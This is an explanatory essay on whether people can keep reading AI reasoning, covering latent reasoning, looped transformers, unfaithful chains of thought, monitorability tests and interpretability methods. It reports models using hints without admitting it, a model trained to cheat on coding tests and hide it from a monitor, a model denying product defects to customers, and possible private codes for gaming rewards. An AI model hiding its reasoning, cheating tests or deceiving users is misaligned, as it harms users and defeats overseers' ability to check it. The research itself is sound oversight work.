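A model whose wording has drifted away from ordinary English still writes its reasoning down. But a model can also reason in its activations, where nobody can read the reasoning without first interpreting the network. How much it can do this depends on how far it can reason before it has to produce a token. People first hoped that chains of thought would be informative because they observed that models can't reason very far before then.

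### Why a long calculation has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. On hard tasks it may have to, because it has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results. On easier tasks it may do so only because it tends to, and further training can change that tendency.

A transformer has to write out long chains of reasoning because it can take only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing. Inside the network, information never moves from a later layer to an earlier one, so a path that doesn't go through the written text crosses each layer at most once, no matter how many tokens it spans.

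Suppose a prompt lists the contents of a few hundred lockers, each holding a card with the number of another locker. The model has to say where someone would end up after following 64 cards, starting from locker 1. A network with 12 layers that looks up one card per layer gets through 12 cards before it reaches the top, and then it has to write down the number it has reached. For *n* lookups and *L* layers, the number of intermediate results it must write is

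⌈*n* / *L*⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 12 layers the model has to write five locker numbers before it can give the answer, so a reader can check its route at five points. With 24 layers it has to write two, and with 64 layers none.

Korbak and colleagues argue that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. They caution that although some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, the part that would worry a reader may not. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning at all.

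### How scale loosens the constraint

Adding layers is the most obvious way to weaken the constraint, but developers have added layers much more slowly than parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but only about ten times as many layers (126 versus 12). Most of the additional parameters come from wider layers. If only the number of layers mattered, greater size would pose little threat to the readability of long calculations.

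Wider layers can do more at once, though, which sometimes shortens a calculation that looks strictly sequential. In the locker example, suppose the prompt lists the lockers in reverse, so that each card comes after the card it points to. In one layer, the network can look up the next card for every locker at the same time and record where a person starting there would be after two cards. In the following layer, each locker's entry looks up the entry it points to and records the position after four cards. Six layers are enough for 2⁶ = 64 cards. The 12-layer network that seemed to need five written notes could do without them if it had the capacity to process all the lockers in parallel and had learned this method in training.

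Networks can also memorize intermediate results. A model that has learned that 17 × 23 is 391 doesn't have to multiply, so the number of steps a person would take is a poor guide to how many a network needs. Only steps that no shortcut can remove force a model to write out its reasoning, and a larger network has room for more shortcuts. Korbak and colleagues expected fewer tasks to have the externalized reasoning property as models learned to do more complex reasoning in their activations.

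### Hints that models used and didn't mention

Models don't reliably put their reasoning into words out of habit. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or metadata that contains the answer. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

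When Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its answer from a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other 75% of Claude's cases, its reasoning gave some other argument for the answer. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. More reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, but it leveled off at 28% on one set and 20% on the other.

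This makes a chain of thought less reliable as an explanation of why a model gave a particular answer. It has less bearing on the serial-steps argument, because copying an answer from a hint takes hardly any steps and the model never needed to write about it. Korbak and colleagues also criticize faithfulness tests in general for not separating what a model has to write from what it tends to write.

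In an older Anthropic paper, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues checked how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. If the answer is the same either way, the reasoning probably didn't contribute much. On most of the tasks, models past a certain size depended less on their written reasoning as they got larger.

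Lanham and colleagues called larger models' written reasoning less faithful, but the tasks stayed the same while the models improved. A large model that can answer a question immediately doesn't need the explanation it writes, just as an adult who shows the working for 6 × 7 does so for someone else's benefit. The open question was whether models would still need written reasoning for harder tasks as they improved.

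### What models can now do without writing

Researchers can test this by telling a model to answer at once. To compare models, they often express the results as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long people take over them. They collect tasks of different lengths, record how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve such as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

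where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that solves 90% of 5-minute problems, 50% of 20-minute problems and 10% of 80-minute problems has a horizon of 20 minutes.

Before models are released, the UK's AI Security Institute tests how much they can reason without writing anything down. The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. No model the institute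 had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

These minutes estimate difficulty, and they don't translate into steps. A student who spends 40 minutes on a problem may spend 30 of them on approaches that fail, while a model that recognizes the type of problem can go straight to the one that works. Competition problems also have unusually short statements and answers, whereas planning a long task on a computer requires results that the model can get only by acting. Still, people can no longer count on half-hour mathematics problems to force a model to write out its reasoning.

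draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence from several developers. By the account of Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a short summary written by an AI model, the post estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks of about 25 minutes without visible reasoning, with a range from 15 to 50. If the trend continues, models will be able to do hour-long tasks this way in 2027. That is a little over one doubling away.

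The 25-minute figure and the institute's 40-minute figure don't conflict, because they come from different tests and perhaps different models, and 40 falls within the post's range. Outsiders have trouble measuring this because they can't always turn off a model's reasoning. For Claude models, the post excluded any model that reasoned in more than 10% of its samples, and counted any remaining samples with reasoning as wrong. Counting those samples as wrong makes the models look worse at answering directly than they are.

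A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when given the chance. So the horizon is closer to an upper limit on how much reasoning a model leaves unwritten than an estimate of it.

### Better prediction means less need to write

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect how much a reader can learn from the chains of thought of the company's own models. They used two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the perplexity of the pretrained model fell, and also with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated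 data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues work at the company that has relied most on monitoring models through their chains of thought. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude from them that this monitoring will become harder as developers scale toward more intelligent systems.

According to draganover, OpenAI has published how its pretrained models' time horizons without a chain of thought relate to their perplexity. Barlark describes the plot as a straight line that implies exponential growth. If the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line as perplexity falls, every equal improvement in perplexity multiplies the horizon by the same factor. For example, if that factor were two, three equal improvements would take a model from 6 minutes to 12, 24 and then 48, but a developer watching only perplexity would not see that the gains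 in minutes were growing.

This connection is unsurprising, since pretraining makes a network predict finished text without writing out the working behind it. When a textbook states that the roots of *x*² − 7*x* + 12 are 3 and 4, the model has to predict the "3" immediately after "are". Training on trillions of tokens of such text gives it a lot of practice at answering without written steps.

This creates a problem for the human-text argument. People leave out steps because their readers can fill them in or don't need them, and a network trained to predict their writing learns to fill them in internally. The training that is supposed to give a model human concepts therefore also teaches it to reason without writing out the steps. Both effects get stronger as the model gets better at prediction.

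A correlation across models doesn't prove that better prediction is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and to have had more training of other kinds. According to Barlark, the LessWrong post reports a similar relationship in 25 models with public weights, which at least makes it unlikely to be a quirk of OpenAI's methods. The post measured perplexity on internal code, documents and Slack messages from one alignment team, which is an odd test but uses text that nobody could have trained on.

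In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers' progress and setting common safety standards. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a model that gives the next token a high probability can store it in few bits, and he regards most other methods as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. By that view, perplexity is close to a measure of intelligence. If lower perplexity also makes reasoning less visible, then holding perplexity steady to keep reasoning visible would mean holding back nearly everything developers want from a model.

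The post points out that stopping improvements in perplexity wouldn't be enough either, because a developer could still make the model do more internally by changing its architecture.

### Using the same layers more than once

The change that has attracted the most attention is recurrent depth, in which a network (also called a looped transformer) passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping makes the model deeper by adding sequential steps, but it doesn't add parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

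Geiping and colleagues built an example with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. It has two layers at the start, four in the middle and two at the end. The network has 8 sequential steps if the middle four layers run once, and 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 if they run 32 times. That is slightly more than the number of layers in Llama 3.1 405B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. At one card per layer, the model would have to write seven intermediate numbers to solve the locker problem with 8 steps, but would not need to write any with 132.

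The idea is much older than the recent argument about it. A long post by the technical writer Sebastian Raschka traces it from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to recent models from ByteDance and others. 华尔街见闻 published a Chinese translation of the post as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*.

Looping only lets a model think longer before it writes. Korbak and colleagues also mention designs that could remove the need to write entirely, by reasoning in what they call a continuous latent space. People often call this reasoning "neuralese". In one such design, the network feeds its final activations back into the first layer in place of a word. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits. A list of 7,168 activations stored at 16 bits each takes up almost 115,000 bits, more than 7,000 times as much. Even a small part of that could hold more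 information than a sentence.

Developers would have obvious reasons to let a model reason in its activations instead of in words. English is a slow way for a network to pass information from one step to the next, and Fabien Roger's argument that a private language is too hard to learn doesn't apply if the network can use the activations it already has. But anyone trying to follow the model's reasoning would lose nearly everything, since there would be no words to read.

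### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI was expected to release GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that it uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

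Pachocki replied the same week. He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny that Astra loops. He also described chain-of-thought monitoring as fragile and "trending in a negative direction, for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (quoted at greater length in Reece 2026, *Astra*).

The factor of two rules out the extreme case. If one pass through GPT-4 allowed 100 steps in sequence, one pass through Astra would allow at most 200. A model that loops a few extra times still has to write to get through a calculation of several thousand steps, while a model that reasons in neuralese doesn't. But a doubling does matter. In the locker example, going from 12 layers to 24 reduced the written notes from five to two. Hashim notes that some critics objected more to the precedent than to the amount, because they think no company should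 give up any readable reasoning for performance.

Raschka also doubts that looping has made Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors. The system card acknowledges the change, but he sees no evidence that ties it to the architecture. His simpler explanation for shorter chains of thought is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less.

Fewer mistakes must be part of why the reasoning gets shorter. A model that used to try three methods and now tries only the right one writes less, but it still writes down every step that matters. Fewer mistakes can't explain, however, why a model solves 40-minute problems without writing any working. Some of the reasoning that earlier models had to write down now happens inside the network, whether or not Astra uses this ability in ordinary work.

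It is harder to say how much looping contributed. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its line relating perplexity to ability without a chain of thought, which pulls the line toward Astra and makes Astra look typical. The LessWrong post refitted the line without Astra. According to Barlark, Astra then scores about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores about 8 above it on another. If earlier models typically scored within 2 points of the line, a gap of 6.6 standard deviations would mean Astra scored about 13 points higher than its perplexity predicts.

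These numbers are less decisive than they look, because a few earlier models give an unreliable estimate of the normal scatter and Astra lies beyond their range. Something else new in Astra could also have raised its result. Still, we would expect a gap this large if looping had added to the effect of better prediction.

Pachocki's statement, read closely, is mostly consistent with this. He said that the *trend* doesn't depend on architecture, and in ordinary transformers the ability to reason without writing it out was indeed rising as prediction improved. He did not say that architecture has no effect, and two months later he co-wrote the OpenAI paper that found some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A company that gave up looping would slow the loss of visible reasoning but probably not stop it.

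### Longer reasoning tells a reader more

The best evidence on the other side also comes from OpenAI. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes 13 evaluations that test whether a second model, the monitor, can work out something about a model's behavior from what that model wrote. Some change the prompt, as Chen and colleagues did, and the monitor has to detect the change. Others use problems that only a few methods can solve, and the monitor has to identify which method the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

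Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned longer. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought also worked substantially better than looking only at actions and answers. A notable exception was a set of questions about flattering the user, where the reasoning revealed very little. The two large reinforcement learning runs examined did not make the reasoning much less informative. It became more informative early in training, which agrees with what Xiong and colleagues found in much smaller models.

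OpenAI varied how much effort a model put in and found that more reasoning from the same model tends to reveal more. Chen and colleagues found that when models hid their use of a hint, their chains of thought were longer on average than when they admitted it. Both findings can be true, because Chen and colleagues compared responses to different questions, and hard questions tend to produce long reasoning whether or not the model mentions the hint. Length alone therefore doesn't make a chain of thought trustworthy.

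The most useful experiment varied model size. The researchers pretrained a family of models, making the networks deeper and wider as they scaled up, with the largest using a hundred times as much computation as the smallest. They then gave all the models reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several levels of effort and compared models of different sizes at points where they were equally capable. They had reason to expect the written reasoning of larger models to be less informative, because each token involves more computation, which gives the model more opportunity to think in its activations. But small models might also be worse at using their written reasoning, which would have the opposite effect.

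In general, a developer could run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large one at low effort, get nearly the same ability, and learn more from its written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports the same preference for longer chains of thought. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a monitorability tax.

A rough calculation shows how much extra compute it might take to get more written reasoning by using a smaller model. A network does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose a large model with 100 billion active parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and a small one with 20 billion needs 8,000. The large model does about 200 trillion operations and the small one 320 trillion, so the developer uses 60% more compute and gets eight times as much reasoning to read. That might be a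 small expense for a bank that wants to check how an agent handles transfers, but a company answering a billion casual questions a day would spend a lot of money on text nobody reads.

OpenAI's comparison leaves out time. Models generate tokens one after another, so 8,000 tokens will usually take longer than 1,000, even from a faster model. The researchers trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes was noticeably out of line with the rest, perhaps by chance. They also measured ability on the kinds of task the models had trained on. A small model that matches a large one on familiar coding problems may fall behind on unfamiliar ones, so the developer could be giving up more than the tax suggests.

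The finding also casts doubt on one of Raschka's arguments. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and that nobody calls Sol less interpretable as a result. But perhaps Sol is less interpretable. If longer reasoning is typically more informative, a monitor may well learn more from Luna's reasoning than from Sol's. That could be true even if Sol's is shorter only because Sol makes fewer mistakes, since a mistake that a model writes down and corrects can show a reader what it was trying to do.

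Developers can get some of the benefit without switching models. OpenAI's researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint, and let the monitor read the new reasoning. This generally helped the monitor, most of all when the original reasoning was brief. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. These results are preliminary, and the method depends on the model writing down afterwards what it left out the first time.

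Training can also make models more likely to write informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that makes a model's own output easier to predict. This reward improved monitoring of three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. But a model that has learned to do a calculation internally can still do it without writing out the steps.

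The smaller model is a better answer to that problem because it can do less of the work without writing it down. It is uncertain how long this will last, because Li found that small models are catching up with the large ones of a few years ago. If they also keep getting better at predicting text, the relationship Wang and colleagues found suggests they will need to write less. Developers who want the same amount of visible reasoning would then have to choose ever smaller models or harder problems.

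## Can models be built or translated so that people understand them?

Running a smaller model for longer keeps more of its reasoning in writing but doesn't make the network itself easier to read. Developers can also build a model around concepts people have already named, reward it for reasoning that reveals more about its answers, or have another model describe the first model's activations in English.

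### Building in named concepts

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to search a trained network for familiar concepts, although ordinary training does nothing to organize the network around those concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features. They work at Guide Labs, which sells an alternative that gives the model a fixed list of concepts during pretraining and makes its predictions pass through them.

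To compile the list, they had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. They merged these into more than 33,000 concepts, such as state elections and Mediterranean cuisine, and trained another model to mark where the concepts appear in over a trillion tokens of training text.

The concepts enter the network through a concept module, which sits between the last transformer layer and the step that turns activations into word probabilities. The module rebuilds the final activations as a sum:

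**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

Here **k** combines concepts from the list, **u** combines extra concepts that the model discovered in training, and **ε** is whatever is left over. The final step multiplies this sum by a list of weights **w**<sub>*y*</sub> for each candidate word *y*, so the word's score splits up in the same way:

score(*y*) = **w**<sub>*y*</sub> · **k** + **w**<sub>*y*</sub> · **u** + **w**<sub>*y*</sub> · **ε**

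Suppose the model gives "olive" a score of 6. In the module, 3.5 of this might come from the concept of Mediterranean cuisine, 1 from shopping lists, 1 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. If a developer removes the cuisine concept, the score drops by exactly 3.5. No later layer can compensate for the removal, so self-repair can't hide the effect the way it did when researchers removed attention heads from GPT-2 Small.

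The sum would still be exact if the model put everything into the remainder, but then the sum would explain nothing. Guide Labs therefore adds loss terms that train the module to detect the labeled concepts, rebuild the activations accurately, and keep discovered concepts from duplicating labeled ones.

The module shows which concepts raised the score of "olive", but not how the layers below worked out that the text was about Mediterranean cooking. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable, and they warn that a concept can encode information that its label doesn't mention. If the "sports" concept also encodes a person's gender, the module will still correctly show how much that concept contributed, but a reader who sees only the word "sports" will miss part of the reason.

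### What happens when these models grow

Guide Labs trained models of this kind across three orders of magnitude of computation. The largest, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. The company's June 2026 post reports that four measures improved with scale: how accurately the module detects labeled concepts, how well it separates named concepts from discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts instead of the remainder, and how well the words a concept promotes match its label.

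In August, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separated the effect of parameters, *P*, from that of training tokens, *D*. For each measure *m*, it fitted

*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A*<sub>*P*</sub> *P*<sup>−α</sup> + *A*<sub>*D*</sub> *D*<sup>−β</sup>)

where *e* is the value that the measure approaches as both grow. The exponents α and β set how quickly each part of the shortfall shrinks. If α were 0.3, for example, a model with ten times the parameters would have half the shortfall that comes from size, and the same shortfall as before from lack of data.

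More parameters mainly improved the detection and separation of concepts, while more data mainly brought the concepts closer to what their human labels mean. A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to trade one against the other, because training takes roughly 6*PD* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the same computation could train a model with 16 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. According to the fits, the larger model would separate its concepts more cleanly than Steerling-8B, but the concepts would match their labels less closely.

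Guide Labs presents this as evidence against the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret, but the evidence is about models built this way, and an ordinary model has no concept module to score. The measures cover things the company trained the models to do, so improvement with scale is a bit like a falling training loss. Steerling-8B is also small compared with Mistral Large 4, which has 125 times as many parameters. The company has an interest in the result, and none of the four measures tests whether people who read the concepts can predict what the model will do.

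The list of concepts comes from text that people wrote, so it can't contain an idea nobody has had. If such a model learned the regularity that no author of the drug trial knew, it would have to represent that regularity in the discovered concepts or the remainder, where it would have no name. As these models become more capable, it would be useful to know how much of their predictions passes through the named concepts alone.

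Models with the module predicted text slightly worse than models without it, and the gap stayed about the same size as the models grew. The module makes up 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to make up less than 1% in the largest models.

Comparisons with other companies' models are less clear. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, and Guide Labs says it outperforms models trained with comparable computation. It scores higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), which used about twice as much computation, but lower than LLaDA 8B (61.8), which also used about twice as much. LLaDA is the most similar of the three to Steerling because both are diffusion models, which learn by filling in masked words. The gap between them may come from the training data rather than the concepts, so the company's own comparison of models with and without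 the module is a better guide to the module's effect on performance.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself easier to follow. They trained small networks on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread a concept over many units.

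They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as many units as they could without performance falling below a set standard. They removed a unit by freezing it at its average activation. The circuits that remained were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

One circuit closes a string of text with the matching quotation mark. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

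Another circuit controls whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realized that this should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.04 over 50, which could be too low to indicate nesting. The network did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake they hadn't yet seen is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible label would be.

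Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day, for circuits chosen because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues call the networks themselves "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they will probably never match the best models. Making a network sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Widening it while keeping the same number of surviving weights improves both prediction and interpretability. But keeping the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of surviving weights remains a challenge, and Kimi K3, by comparison, uses about 104 billion parameters for each token.

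*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary networks. Even if sparse networks can't compete with ordinary ones, they might help explain them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, adding layers called bridges that convert each network's activations into the other's. Researchers could then study the sparse network as a stand-in for the ordinary one, though the results so far are preliminary.

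Steerling's module works in a model of useful size but covers only the last step of the computation. Researchers can follow a computation from start to finish in the sparse networks, but so far only for tasks about as hard as matching quotation marks.

### Rewarding reasoning that reveals the answer

A developer can also leave the network's design alone and use training to change what it writes. Rewarding text that looks good is risky, as Google's accidental penalty on written shortcuts showed. Bakker and Anwar instead reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows, whatever that output is.

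The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model answers a prompt *x* several times, and each attempt *i* has its own reasoning *z*<sub>*i*</sub> and output *o*<sub>*i*</sub>. The reward for an attempt is

*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/|*o*<sub>*i*</sub>|) [log π(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>*i*</sub>) − log((1/*n*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> π(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>*k*</sub>))]

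where π is the probability the model gives to an output after a particular prompt and piece of reasoning, *n* is the number of attempts, and |*o*<sub>*i*</sub>| is the length of the output in tokens.

Suppose there are four attempts, and the first output is a single token. The model gives that token a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning from the first attempt, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning had been so vague that the token had a probability of 0.3 whichever attempt's reasoning came before it, the reward would be zero.

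A model could game this reward with a private code, for instance by starting its reasoning with "Okay" when it is going to falsify a result and "Well" when it isn't. To discourage this, Bakker and Anwar penalize the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given piece of reasoning. "Okay" didn't lead to falsified results before the training, so the penalty discourages the model from giving it that meaning. They also cap the rewards of the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training concentrates on the rest. The reward comes from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which used it alongside other rewards. In Bakker and Anwar's work, it needs no monitor and no examples of bad behavior, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

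In one test, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to pass the visible tests in programming problems while hiding its cheating from a monitor. They used hidden tests to check which programs worked, and compared the new reward with one that only encouraged longer reasoning.

| | Before | Reward for length | Reward for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 64.4% | 26.6% |
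| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 26.5% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor catches | 1.4% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| Other programs it flags by mistake | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

Before the training, about 851 out of 1,000 programs cheated without the monitor noticing, and afterwards about 167 did. Most of the improvement came from less cheating, although the reward had no term for cheating. Bakker and Anwar swapped reasoning between the old and new models and found that the gain in working programs came mainly from the new reasoning, which the old model would also have turned into correct code. The training therefore changed what the model did as well as how much it revealed. The change in behavior is welcome here, but a developer who only wanted to find out what the existing model was doing would end up studying a somewhat different model.

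In another test, a model with 120 billion parameters had learned to deny product defects to customers and hide that it was doing so. Training with the reward lowered its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the conversations involving a defect. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% before the training.

The reward also partly reversed the harm done by training the same base model to reason briefly. That training had lowered a judge model's rating of the completeness and readability of its reasoning on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the reward recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The programming result is better evidence, because a judge rating completeness and readability would also have given Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 a high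 score.

Bakker and Anwar found direct signs of greater faithfulness there too. Before training, the model often described a general solution but wrote a program that contained only the answers to the visible tests. After training, its description matched the program more often. On three sets of harmful requests, the monitor also became better at predicting whether a response would be safe, but the model's reasoning influenced the response no more than before.

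The formula rewards reasoning only for information that distinguishes one output from the others. If a model cheats in the same way on every attempt, admitting it in the reasoning doesn't make any of the outputs easier to predict, so the admission earns no reward. The method should therefore work best on behavior that varies from one attempt to the next. Bakker and Anwar say they don't yet know how well the gains survive further training or deliberate efforts to evade monitors.

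### Translating activations into English

When a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, researchers can look for that reasoning only in the model's activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. By December 2026 it had moved toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behavior and monitoring activations directly. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

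One way to read a model's activations is to train a second language model to answer questions about them. This training requires examples with known answers, but no existing reference lists what activations mean. *LatentQA*, a 2024 paper by Pan and colleagues, generated the answers instead. For example, researchers can instruct a model to talk like a pirate and record its activations during a conversation. They then train the second model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the assistant's tone, which they already know from the instruction.

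Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks. They used about a million examples, which included questions about instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and exercises in guessing the text just before or after the recorded activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the model it will explain. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each of these the researchers add a recorded activation **v** to the decoder's own activation **h**:

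**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖

The second term rescales the recorded activation to the same length as the decoder's own, so the decoder can take in activations of any length. Training a decoder for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

A decoder may seem to interpret activations when it is only recovering the input text and guessing the rest. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues tested it on facts that were not in the text. They trained models on invented biographies, gave them only a person's name, and asked the decoder about that person's favorite food or sport. It was right about 14% of the time with open models and 35% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. With models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used the model's internals.

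Those results show that the decoder finds some information a reader of the text wouldn't have, but that it is usually wrong on these tasks. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it tends to answer even when it has little information to base an answer on. A person who asks it one question about a real model has no easy way to know whether the answer is correct.

### Explanations that another model can reverse

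Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with most of the known answers. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody can check the description directly, so a description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is accurate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) gives the reward as

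*r* = −‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

where **h** is the original activation and **ĥ** the rebuilt one, both scaled to length 1. If **h** is (0.6, 0.8), a description that leads to (0.8, 0.6) earns −0.08, and one that leads to (1, 0) earns −0.8.

Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It traced unexpected replies in Russian to badly formatted training data, and found signs that the model treated some situations as tests without writing that it did. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and that on 7 of them the model never wrote that it was being tested. But the descriptions also mentioned tests in about 4% of ordinary conversations, so at a rate of 5%, about four in five mentions might be noise. A more convincing result is that the rate changed as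 expected when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic or changed the activations associated with being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. This is Šekrst and Geld's main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for its new word for single-sentence answers. The word got another Google model to answer briefly, but a person couldn't tell from it what kind of answer was meant.

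### The vault and the camera

Another problem would remain even if every description were in plain English. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and people choose an action by watching the predicted videos.

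Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the video still shows a diamond. The system may need to represent the theft to predict the video well, because the photograph could later slip or cast an odd shadow. Its activations would then encode that the diamond is gone, but the people watching the video would not know.

They could train a translator to read the activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", using cases they had judged themselves. At least two translators would do well on those cases. One reports what the activations represent about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

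| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer from the activations | Answer a viewer would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

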